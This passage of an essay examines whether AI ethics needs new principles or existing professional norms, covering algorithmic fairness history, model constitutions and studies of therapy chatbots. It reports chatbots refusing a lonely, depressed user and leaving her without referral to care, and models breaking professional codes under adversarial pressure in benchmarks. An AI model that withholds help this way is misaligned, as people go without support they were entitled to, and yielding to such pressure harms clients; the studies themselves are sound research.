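Mittelstadt's first three points are about AI development as an occupation, and they look less serious if we consider what the system is for. A company that builds a diagnostic tool can adopt the aims of medicine and consult doctors' standards, even if its engineers have few of their own. Mittelstadt partly accepts this when he writes that AI becomes entangled in the ethics of the "vocations and practices in which it is embedded." The fourth point is harder to answer in this way. Even if a therapist's duty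 of confidentiality applies to a chatbot, a licensing board cannot punish the company behind it if that company never needed a licence.

Mittelstadt therefore suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems. He calls it "a regulatory oddity" that we license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace them. This is a modest own-ethics claim, about a profession rather than a new moral theory. Mussgnug worries that it could backfire, since developers who identify mainly with their shared technical skills may care even less about the fields their systems enter.

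### Turning principles into practice

One reply to Mittelstadt is that common principles are useful even if they settle little. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for applying AI principles, compares AI4People's list with those of the EU, the OECD and a group in Beijing, and finds that they largely agree. It argues that people would find it harder to design AI together without this common framework.

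Others have tried to supply the missing methods. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) adapts a practice from safety engineering, in which a system's makers present a structured argument, with evidence, that it is safe enough to use. To make a similar ethical case, the makers would have to argue that the system brings benefits, does no unjustified harm, respects people's autonomy and is just, with justice taking priority over the other principles. The paper uses the four medical principles because people who are not philosophers have already been able to use them. Since each argument has to address a particular system in a particular setting, it could include a hospital's or a bank's own norms, but the four principles don't guarantee that it will.

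Like AI4People, *P4AI* (2021) adds a fifth principle to the four, but its fifth is enforcement, meaning that researchers should hold themselves and their community accountable. This identifies the right problem, but listing accountability as a principle does not give anyone the power to impose it.

In a 2025 essay, Dominic Burbidge argued that programming is a practice with moral ends of its own, like medicine, and that AI ethics should begin with the character of programmers. *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, a reply in The New Atlantis, accepted this as a starting point but objected that good programmers also need companies that let them act well. Mittelstadt similarly recommended that AI ethics cover businesses and organisations as well as individuals.

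*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) reports that the gap persists because frameworks of principles rarely detail how to choose data, train models to behave well, or monitor them after release. Legislators have done more about accountability, most visibly in the EU's AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* now includes a table of the four principles and their "statutory homes".

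### A new ethics for AI agents?

Most of the principles date from a time when an AI system usually did one job, such as sorting job applications. Developers now sell agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. In August 2025, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that agents raise new questions about safety, people's relationships with machines, and how agents and people will coordinate in society. Their article, "We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents", combines the new-issues claim with the own-ethics claim.

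The argument is stronger for some of these questions than for others. A company's responsibility for false information that its agent gives a customer is a familiar matter. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. It is less obvious which existing norms fit a companion program that talks to someone every day for years, remembers everything and belongs to a company that can alter its personality overnight. A friend, a carer and a therapist each have some of the relevant duties, but none is in quite the same position.

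Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, searched a philosophy index for peer-reviewed work on the ethics of AI agents published since 2023. They found 33 papers and sorted their concerns into eight themes. The five most common principles from the 2019 survey all reappear among these themes. Other themes, such as delegation, the nature of AI agency and relationships between people and AI, fit the 2019 list less well.

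Cheong and colleagues argue that the ethical questions about agents that write software come up inside ordinary engineering work, and they do not conclude that agents need a separate ethics. An agent that adds a feature to a program also decides how long to keep users' data and whether a blind person's screen reader will work with the new screen. The developer who approves the change may not notice these decisions. The researchers recommend keeping each change small enough for a person to review and recording who approved it, both of which extend existing good practice.

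### Constitutions and model specifications

AI companies now also write principles for the models themselves. In 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a list of principles from sources that included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The company used it to train the model to criticise and revise its own answers. In a much longer version, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes Claude as a new kind of entity, which is a new-issues claim. But Anthropic also tells Claude to follow contextual norms, by asking it to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its place. When Claude helps a journalist, for example, it should check facts and sources as a good journalist would.

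The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, was published in May 2024 and required models to comply with applicable laws. On medical, legal and financial questions, models were to give useful information without giving regulated advice, and to suggest a professional where appropriate. This instruction takes the rules of those professions for granted, so OpenAI was plainly not making the no-rules claim. But it deals with those rules by keeping the chatbot just short of professional practice. A user who asks whether she has bipolar disorder may not see much difference between information and advice.

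Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, complain that most research on AI ethics assumes one general set of values, although people now use the same model for translation, legal work and medical advice. They cite Anthropic's constitution as an example and say it aims to align the model with global ethics. That description fits the 2023 version better than the 2026 one, which includes the advice about professionals.

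Asscher and Musolesi compare a model to a person who works as both a translator and a doctor. We would expect this person to follow the ethics of translation when translating and those of medicine when advising patients, while keeping some general moral principles in both roles. Professional and general ethics can conflict. A translator is normally supposed to reproduce what the original text says, even if it is hateful, while a general principle of avoiding harm might favour softening it. Similarly, lawyers owe their clients a degree of partisanship that would be unfair in most other settings. Asscher and Musolesi argue that what a model does when the two conflict depends on the professional ethics it has absorbed, its general ethics, which of them takes priority, and the details of the situation.

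They think models already learn some professional ethics from their training texts, though perhaps partially or inconsistently, so these norms do not have to be invented. They do make a limited new-issues claim, that a single system now does the work of many professions and has to reconcile their standards with its general values. A person with two professions has the same problem on a smaller scale.

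Their argument also raises a problem for Mussgnug's alternative. If professional norms are to guide AI, somebody has to decide which ones, and professionals disagree. Translators argue about how much they owe to the original text and how much to the client. Scholars also disagree about whether professional duties should give way to general morality when the two conflict. Asscher and Musolesi propose testing what a model currently favours by giving it a series of nearly identical cases and noting where its answer changes. They suggest that developers could then retrain it to favour something else, but admit that both the assessment and the choice of a better standard would be partly subjective.

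## How much of algorithmic fairness was already known?

Fairness appears in most of the AI guidelines, and computer scientists have worked particularly hard to express it mathematically. Their field, algorithmic fairness, studies how to tell whether a predictive system disadvantages a group and how to correct the disadvantage. The field became widely known in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend.

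ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high rating meant the same for everyone, because high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate. Both sides' figures were correct, and by early 2017 several teams of researchers had proved that a program normally can't be fair in both senses at once.

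Researchers in educational testing had found much the same thing in 1971. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) compares the definitions of fairness in computer science with those that testing researchers published between 1966 and 1976, and finds that several are identical.

### Ten years of test fairness

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by most larger employers and by universities that took federal money. People soon asked whether the tests these institutions used were discriminatory. In 1966, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Her definition uses the single line that best predicts college grades from test scores for all students together. The test is biased if that line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for one group. Cleary compared SAT scores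 with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted better grades for Black students than they earned.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still reject too many capable people from one group. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would have succeeded should be the same in every group. He also wanted researchers to judge the "fair use of the test scores, rather than … the scores themselves."

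Two more definitions followed in 1973. Nancy Cole proposed that a test should select the same share of each group's capable members. Robert Linn described, but did not recommend, a rule that the same share of those selected should succeed in each group. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added the matching conditions for people who would fail and people whom the test rejects. Computer scientists later arrived at these definitions too, and now call Cole's "equality of opportunity" and Linn's "predictive parity".

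### A worked example

Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed in the job | 500 | 200 |
| Selected by the test | 500 | 200 |
| Selected and succeed | 400 | 160 |
| Precision: share of those selected who succeed (Linn) | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate: share of capable applicants selected (Cole) | 80% | 80% |
| Thorndike's ratio | 1 | 1 |
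| False positive rate: share of unsuitable applicants selected | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The test is fair by Linn's, Cole's and Thorndike's definitions. But it selects 100 of the 500 unsuitable applicants in Group A and only 40 of the 800 in Group B, so an unsuitable applicant from Group A is four times as likely to get the job.

The selection rates would also attract a regulator's attention. In 1978 the US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law adopted the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls harder on one group, whether or not anybody intended it. Here, Group B's rate is two-fifths of Group A's. To meet the four-fifths threshold, the employer could select 400 people from Group B, but at most half of them would succeed. It could instead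 cut Group A's selections to 250, but this would turn away at least half of that group's capable applicants.

A test that fails the rule may still be legal. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains that failing is the first step of a longer legal argument. The employer can answer that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can then try to show that the employer refused to use an equally effective test that discriminates less. Those questions depend on what the job involves and what other tests exist, which the table does not show.

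The unequal false positive rates follow from the other figures. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its applicants who would succeed. Let *h* be the hit rate and *v* the precision. The test correctly selects a share *hp* of all applicants. These people make up a share *v* of everyone selected, so the test selects *hp*/*v* in total and wrongly selects *hp*/*v* − *hp*, which equals *hp*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing this by 1 − *p*, the share who would fail, gives:

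false positive rate = *h* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If both groups have the same hit rate and precision, only the last factor, the odds that an applicant would succeed, can differ. Those odds are 1 for Group A (500 to 500) and 1/4 for Group B (200 to 800). Group A's false positive rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.25 × 1, or 20%, and Group B's is 5%. The false positive rates can be equal only if the groups have the same base rate, or if the test never selects anyone who would fail.

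Now suppose the same figures come from a court, where "succeed" means "reoffend" and "select" means "keep in jail". The court would jail 20% of the people in Group A who would not have reoffended and 5% of those in Group B. In hiring, this kind of mistake gives someone a job, but here it takes away someone's freedom. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to decide how much the difference matters.

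### What the proofs of 2016 and 2017 added

Chouldechova published this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) and applied it to COMPAS. In data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, equal precision and equal hit rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also had unequal hit rates, which widened the gap.

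Chouldechova then worked out how such a gap would affect sentences. If a high-risk rating added two years to a sentence, then with the false positive rates in the example, people who would not have reoffended would serve on average almost five extra months in Group A and a little over one in Group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They proposed three fairness conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people who get a score of 30% reoffend. Those who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should those who won't.

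Their proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who will reoffend. The group's base rate, *p*, is the share who will reoffend, *y* is their average score, and *x* is the average score of those who won't. Dividing by the size of the group gives (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). If two groups have different base rates but the same *x* and *y*, this can hold for both only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. So the three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

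Richard Darlington had found the same two exceptions in 1971, using correlations between group membership, test scores and later success. Under a condition close to calibration, the correlation between group and score equals the correlation between group and success divided by the correlation between score and success. Under a condition close to equal error rates, the correlation between group and score equals the product of the other two. If score and success are positively correlated, both conditions can hold only when that correlation is 1, which means perfect prediction, or when the correlation between group and success is 0, which means that the groups succeed equally often.

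Darlington's result was less general. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that his conditions match the modern ones exactly only if all three variables follow a joint normal distribution, which is impossible when one of the variables is membership in one of two groups. Kleinberg and colleagues made no such assumption. They also proved that scores that come close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of the exceptions, whether the scores come from human judges or computers.

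The newer researchers also avoided a mistake made by Petersen and Novick, who rejected the combination of equal hit rates and equal false positive rates because they wrongly thought it required equal base rates. In the example, the employer could select 160 of Group B's 200 capable applicants and 160 of its 800 unsuitable ones, which would match Group A's rates of 80% and 20%. Only the precision would differ, falling to 50% in Group B. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published a method for building predictors that meet both conditions while staying as accurate as possible.

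### Why testing researchers gave up

After a special issue of a testing journal in 1976, research into mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have almost stopped. The researchers had several definitions and no agreed way to choose between them. Linn wrote that year that "values are implicit in the models" and that people should deal with them explicitly. Others related the definitions to broader views, for example that each person deserves individual treatment or that groups deserve proportional representation. In 2001, Cole called the results of this research disappointing.

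Meanwhile, officials made the choice without them. In 1981, without public debate, the US Employment Service began to rank each job applicant only against others of the same ethnic group. Congress banned the practice ten years later.

Testing researchers had more lasting success with individual questions. They compare people from different groups who seem to have the same ability, and examine a question more closely if one group gets it right less often. Test designers still use this method, called differential item functioning. In 2018 Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent in machine learning, although researchers could check each of a model's inputs in a similar way.

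### Insurance and a medical school

Insurers had argued about fair prediction even earlier. Ochigame (2020) recounts in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* that in 1881 American life insurance companies began to charge Black customers more, on the grounds that they died younger on average. Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature, proposed a bill to ban the practice in 1884. Its opponents cited death statistics, and Chappelle and his allies answered that the figures described the past and that Black Americans could achieve equality in the future. Massachusetts passed the bill, and five other states passed similar ones.

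In the 1970s, civil rights and feminist activists again attacked the industry's pricing. Insurers defended it as "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk, and by the early 1980s they had helped defeat a federal bill against pricing by sex. They held that an accurate prediction was automatically fair. Today's fairness researchers usually treat accuracy and fairness as separate aims that can conflict, so on this point they are closer to the activists than to the insurers. But Ochigame objects that both approaches ignore whether anyone should sort people by risk at all.

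The best early case of a biased program comes from St George's, a London medical school. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes how a member of staff there wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. He studied how the admissions staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surnames and birthplaces. It gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview for this reason.

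Two senior lecturers reported the program to Britain's Commission for Racial Equality in 1986. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, although the program had only copied what the staff already did. It told medical schools that staff who use such a program must find out what it contains. It also recommended asking about race on application forms, because otherwise nobody could check for discrimination. Researchers still give both pieces of advice about machine learning. The commission didn't need a theory of computer bias to give them. It relied on the Race Relations Act, which had no provisions specific to software.

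In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a general account, "Bias in Computer Systems". They distinguished bias carried over from society, bias that comes from technical choices, and bias that emerges when people use a program in circumstances its designers did not expect. St George's is a clear case of bias carried over from society.

### Models and decisions

In much of the early work on algorithmic fairness, researchers asked whether a model was fair, given its inputs and outputs. Selbst and colleagues, some of whom had done such work, argued that this was a category mistake because fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and a model is only one part of such a system.

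They give the example of a risk score with a guarantee that, at certain cutoffs, racial disparities will stay below some limit. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the score. In practice, some judges ignore it, and others may depart from it more often for defendants of one race. The disparity in who goes to jail could then be much larger than the guarantee allows, even though the model has not changed.

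Selbst and colleagues also warn against moving a definition of fairness from one setting to another. An employer screening CVs may not mind a few extra unsuitable candidates, because interviews come later, but a capable candidate rejected at this stage gets no second chance. In bail decisions, wrongly calling someone dangerous may be the worse mistake. The law also often depends on reasons as well as results, so firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal.

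This criticism is convincing, but much of it was old. Thorndike had asked people to judge how a test was used rather than only its scores, and Linn had said that choosing a definition of fairness depends on values.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) drew on another neglected source, the social sciences. Social scientists distinguish a construct, such as poverty or intelligence, from its operationalisation, which is whatever they measure in its place, and they have standard ways of checking whether the two match. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms described in the fairness literature come from a mismatch that such checks could have revealed.

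Britain's Universal Credit system measured claimants' monthly income by adding up the wages they received within a one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. COMPAS has a similar problem because its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the score partly measures policing. The base rates of 51% and 39% are also arrest rates, so the proofs can show what follows from those rates, but not whether the groups actually commit crimes that often.

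### Moral Columbusing

To "Columbus" something is to claim to have discovered what other people have long known. Mussgnug suggests that AI ethicists who translate established norms to the "realm of AI" might be accused of "moral Columbusing", and gives Jacobs and Wallach as an example. Mussgnug agrees with their advice and objects only to the framing. A model that estimates poverty is a way of measuring poverty, so its makers should already meet the standards of poverty research, without waiting for someone to bring those standards into AI.

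The accusation is unfair to Jacobs and Wallach, who attribute their methods to political science, education and psychology. They acknowledge that social scientists may wonder why they wrote the paper, and call it a bridge between disciplines. Mussgnug is right that a standard can bind people who have never heard of it, but it is still useful to explain the standard in terms they understand.

The charge fits some of the mathematical work better. Kleinberg and colleagues leave the testing research out of their review of related work, although Chouldechova does mention that calibration was an accepted standard in that field. However, proving the incompatibility again took little work, since the proof is about a page long, and the new version was better.

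The more serious consequence was probably that researchers missed what had happened next. Anyone who had read Linn or Cole would have had good reason to doubt that more definitions would settle what fairness requires. They would also have known to ask how people use a score, a question that Selbst and colleagues had to raise again in 2019. Nobody has measured how this delay affected the people whom unfair systems judged. The delay was fairly short, since Hutchinson and Mitchell date the new research from 2011 and presented their history of the old research at the field's conference in 2019.

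Knowing the older norms would not have settled the COMPAS dispute either. The accepted standard in testing was calibration, which COMPAS roughly met, so someone applying that standard would have sided with Northpointe. ProPublica's complaint about error rates was closer to the definitions of Cole and of Petersen and Novick, which testing researchers had discussed but never agreed to adopt. The new work gave people a clear reason to question the established norm.

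### Where fairness research starts now

Some recent research on hiring starts from existing rules. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which is about AI tools for human resources, devotes a chapter to legal standards, including the four-fifths rule and New York City's requirement for bias audits. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that EU courts look at all the circumstances of a case. They may find a system discriminatory even if it passes a fairness metric, or accept a disadvantage that is proportionate and serves a legitimate aim. The paper therefore treats metrics as a way to spot risks, which seems the right use for them.

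Others start from the people involved. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) drew mainly on people in Denmark who had dealt with one recruitment agency, then looked for metrics that matched their views of fairness. This reverses the older order, in which researchers chose a metric first and looked for uses afterwards. The study had not yet tested the metrics on real recommendations. Its next step is to help the agency plan the audits that the EU's AI Act requires.

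American law has banned discrimination in credit since 1974, and lenders have used algorithms to make credit decisions for most of that time. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) write that the resulting compliance programmes are probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice, and call them an "overlooked history". They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers to learn how the programmes work.

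Every interviewee at a lender covered by these laws described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. The team usually starts by ranking models by risk, with those that set prices or approve loans near the top. It then checks whether any of a model's inputs could stand in for race or another protected characteristic. Some lenders sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, and no model may use a variable on the red list. The team also checks the riskiest models for disparate impact. Beyond this common minimum, lenders differ widely in which tests they run and how hard they look for a less discriminatory model.

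Black and colleagues conclude that lenders do this mainly because examiners visit routinely and look for discrimination, whether or not anyone has complained. The agency that enforces employment law mostly waits for complaints. The interviews are good evidence of lenders' procedures, but staff may describe their own programmes too favourably, and the study does not measure how much discrimination the programmes prevented.

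The same change is harder to find in medicine. *Designing for Ethical AI* mentions that researchers can misjudge the fairness of a clinical model if they don't adjust for how risk is distributed among patients, but this is a point about statistics, not a rule of medical practice. The work on hiring and lending also doesn't show what fairness researchers do in general, because the law makes existing rules hard to ignore in those areas. Even there, the gap between research and the law has not closed, and *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) is devoted to it.

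The rules of lending are also changing while researchers learn about them. After Black and colleagues finished their interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate-impact liability from its main fair-credit regulation, although courts have consistently held that the 1974 law itself prohibits disparate impact.

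## Which professional norms does the framing pass over?

Unlike fair-lending rules, many professional norms have no examiners to enforce them. They are found in codes of conduct, methods of diagnosis and shared standards of evidence, and Mussgnug argues that people who build AI tend to overlook them.

### The argument

Mussgnug begins by explaining why contextual norms deserve respect. People in a practice often developed them slowly, after something had gone wrong, so the norms reflect experience that an outsider lacks. Because of these norms, people also know what to expect from each other. A patient who knows that therapists keep secrets can speak freely without first negotiating confidentiality.

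A machine learning researcher typically works on an abstract task, such as predicting a number from an image, and the same method may later serve a hospital or a bank. This makes the methods widely useful, but a developer who ignores where a system will operate also ignores the norms that apply there.

Mussgnug cites a 2022 study as evidence of this abstraction. In it, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential papers from two leading machine learning conferences. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm. The justifications they gave were mostly qualities such as performance, efficiency and novelty. The newest papers were from 2019, and one of the conferences began asking for statements about social impact the following year. Some of the omissions were also reasonable, since research on a faster way to train models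 doesn't involve patients. So the study is good evidence of what researchers valued at the time, but weaker evidence of how companies treat professional norms when they turn research into products.

Mussgnug thinks the uncharted-territory framing makes developers' existing neglect of professional norms worse in two ways. First, if people who debate the ethics of AI mostly discuss new principles, even a conscientious developer who follows the debate may never hear of the old norms. Second, the framing gives developers an excuse. If AI is a moral domain of its own, the norms of psychiatry don't apply to it until somebody argues that they should, so following them seems optional. Mussgnug is cautious here, writing that the framing "can play into" developers' disregard for norms, and does not claim that it is the only cause.

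The method Mussgnug applies to AI ethics itself is not entirely new. *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022) had already extended Nissenbaum's framework from privacy to the full range of human values, with a similar presumption in favour of existing practice.

### Confidentiality and diagnosis

On confidentiality, Mussgnug relies on two reports from 2022. The Mozilla Foundation called mental health apps' handling of personal data a "data harvesting bonanza". Journalists found that Crisis Text Line, a charity that counsels people by text message, had shared conversation data with a for-profit company it had set up to sell customer service software.

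Both cases are troubling, but neither supports the argument well. Mozilla reviewed mental health and prayer apps, many of which had no AI chatbot, and one of the few it approved of, Wysa, was an AI chatbot. Crisis Text Line's counsellors are human volunteers, and its managers could hardly have thought that they were outside mental health care. They ended the data sharing within days of the news. Their defence was that they had removed identifying details and that users had accepted the terms of service. This follows the notice-and-consent approach that Nissenbaum criticised in 2011, which an organisation can adopt without believing anything about AI.

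Diagnosis is a more relevant example. Suppose a woman tells a psychiatrist that she has felt low for months. Depression would explain it, but so might bipolar disorder or an underactive thyroid. The psychiatrist therefore asks about past periods of unusual energy and may order a blood test before making a diagnosis. This caution is justified because antidepressants given alone can set off a manic episode in some people with bipolar disorder. The psychiatrist also has to weigh the benefit of an early diagnosis against the effects of a label, which can change how a patient behaves.

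Mussgnug fears that AI tools will leave out all this and that clinicians will defer to their seemingly objective results. The risk is greater when people use the tools at home. Some patients then arrive sure of their diagnosis, behave accordingly, and want only confirmation and medication, which makes it harder for the psychiatrist to find out what is wrong.

Mussgnug also says that machine learning works purely from statistical correlation and so lacks the awareness a responsible diagnosis requires. That conclusion is too hasty for today's language models, which can ask follow-up questions. Researchers can test whether they ask the right ones. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, describes a model that chose the next treatment about as well as expert clinicians in one structured test. In cases of bipolar depression, it picked poor treatments less often than ordinary clinicians.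 Other tests found large gaps in safety and consistency when models had to manage a case over several exchanges. The model that did well had access to clinical guidelines, which is roughly what Mussgnug would recommend.

### Holding chatbots to professional codes

Iftikhar and colleagues spent eighteen months on the most detailed comparison of chatbots with counselling standards. Seven peer counsellors, all trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), wrote instructions telling language models to act as CBT counsellors. They then talked to the models about their own concerns in 110 sessions and met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong. For another 27 sessions, the researchers took published transcripts of human counselling and had a model write the counsellor's replies. Three licensed psychologists judged the results.

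The researchers sorted the violations they found into 15 kinds under five themes. Some were failures of skill. The models kept classifying quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT category. One client seemed out of touch with reality and believed that her father wished she had never been born. The model responded with sympathy for the burden she carried, and the psychologists agreed that this reinforced a belief a therapist would have questioned.

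Other violations are more relevant to Mussgnug's argument because they seem to be side effects of safety measures meant for any conversation, which can break the norms of therapy. When a client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed, the model said it couldn't help and told her to talk to a professional or someone she trusted. The psychologists called this abandonment, since a therapist who can't treat someone is supposed to help them find care, and the model had not even given her a crisis line. A developer might count the same reply as a safe refusal. In other sessions, messages about abuse by women triggered content warnings, while similar messages about men did not.

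One theme, deceptive empathy, does not fit the idea of carrying old norms over to a new technology. The psychologists used the term for models that say "I understand". A human counsellor who says this is usually doing the job well. The psychologists objected because a machine was saying it, so the researchers had to go beyond the existing standards of good counselling and decide what honesty requires of a chatbot.

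Iftikhar and colleagues did not measure how often violations occur or compare the models with human counsellors. They tested old models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and their contemporaries. Iftikhar told Brown University that human therapists can fail in the same ways, but are held to account through licensing boards and malpractice claims.

Newer models do better, though not reliably. *When Support Crosses the Line* derives 106 principles from Chinese laws and professional codes and tests nine models on 1,058 scenarios in which a simulated client presses the model to break a professional standard, for example by saying that it is the only one she trusts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a standard in its first reply in 7% of scenarios, and within fifteen replies in 31%. The test software searched for whatever kind of pressure worked, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Two models that researchers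 had built for mental health support failed in 78% and 94% of scenarios, worse than most of the general-purpose models. Both date from 2023, so their age may explain the result, but building a model for one profession doesn't guarantee that it will follow that profession's norms.

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would help professionals break their own codes. Its improper requests conflict with clauses in fifteen Russian codes, such as those for notaries and school psychologists, and each is paired with a legitimate request from the same situation. Across fourteen model set-ups, 67% of the answers to the improper requests contained text that broke the code, usually without a warning. For the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 15%. No model refused more than 3% of the legitimate requests.

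The models avoided a breach in 61% of answers where the clause protected confidential information, but in only 25% where it concerned conflicts of interest and 23% where it required a certain procedure. Anichkov and colleagues suggest that general safety training already covers privacy, while models rarely decline a request because it conflicts with a duty specific to a profession. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to measuring what Mussgnug describes, since the models upheld a value from the general lists far more often than the narrower norms. But the gap may have other causes, such as training data that contains far more about privacy than about how a notary must itemise a bill.

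### People who would otherwise get no help

Under Nissenbaum's test, a chatbot's benefits could justify some breaches. Many people who consult a chatbot are not choosing it over a therapist. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak et al., 2026) cites estimates that only 23% of people with depression in rich countries, and 8% in poorer ones, get minimally adequate treatment.

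Trials suggest that chatbots can help people with mental health problems. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) compared a chatbot called Therabot with a waiting list in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users' symptoms improved significantly and that users trusted the chatbot about as much as they would a professional.

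*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which assigned 977 distressed students in Israel to an AI chatbot programme, group therapy or a waiting list for twelve weeks. On a 21-point scale, average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with the AI and rose from 7.5 to 8.7 in each of the other groups. Depression also fell more with the AI than on the waiting list, but not clearly more than with group therapy. The trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders.

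General chatbots may help too. In the pilot trial by Kuta and colleagues, 147 adults used a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbots lowered scores on one measure of depression by about the same amount, but had no significant effect on the other measures.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials and found a moderate benefit for depression and none for anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots used prepared replies, so these results may not apply to newer systems that generate their own.

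These benefits are a good argument against requiring every chatbot to do everything a psychiatrist does. But they don't excuse the breaches that worry Mussgnug most, because a chatbot can relieve depression without its owner selling the transcripts. The Israeli programme shows that a company can keep some professional safeguards. Its software flagged messages that suggested acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them.

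### Measuring poverty from satellite images

Mussgnug's second case is the measurement of poverty, which governments and charities use to decide where aid goes. Because surveys are slow and expensive, researchers train a model on surveyed places to predict poverty from satellite images or phone records, then use it to estimate poverty where there is no survey. In a well-known 2016 study of five African countries, such a model explained up to 75% of the local variation in economic conditions.

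Development economists who do this kind of work are expected to check that a measure tracks what it is meant to track, and to say why they chose it and where it fails. The choice matters because poverty can mean several things. A family whose harvest has failed may eat much less but still own the same house and radio. An index of possessions will miss the change, and so will any model trained to predict that index.

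Mussgnug argues that machine learning researchers often test whether a model predicts the survey measure of poverty without asking whether that measure is a good one, a check that Jacobs and Wallach recommend. Skipping this check leaves no room to debate what poverty is. Mussgnug cites studies in which AI estimates missed short-term changes in people's livelihoods or underestimated extreme poverty.

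A third study that Mussgnug cites as evidence of questionable proxies complicates the case, because it tested conventional statistical formulas from development economics itself. In this 2016 World Bank paper, Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle examined formulas that estimate a household's poverty from things an official can easily check, such as its housing. Using data from nine African countries, they found that the formulas excluded many poor people. Even with a budget that could have ended poverty if officials had known exactly who was poor, no method brought the poverty rate below about three-quarters of its original level. The profession was using poor proxies before machine learning arrived, although economists also exposed them.

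The last norm is that people should be able to understand how officials measure their poverty. If a village loses aid because of a model that nobody can interpret, its residents can't point to the mistake. This is a strong objection to opaque models, but older methods didn't always meet the standard either. Some governments keep their scoring formulas secret so that applicants can't tailor their answers.

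Machine learning researchers can also follow the norms. During the pandemic, Togo used phone data to choose who received emergency cash, and Emily Aiken and colleagues checked the method against surveys. They reported in *Nature* in 2022 that it wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than choosing by region. It would have excluded 9–35% more than a complete register of households, but Togo had no such register. Aiken and colleagues gave the kind of justification Mussgnug asks for, because they compared the new method with the available alternatives and reported where it falls short.

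### Does the framing cause the neglect?

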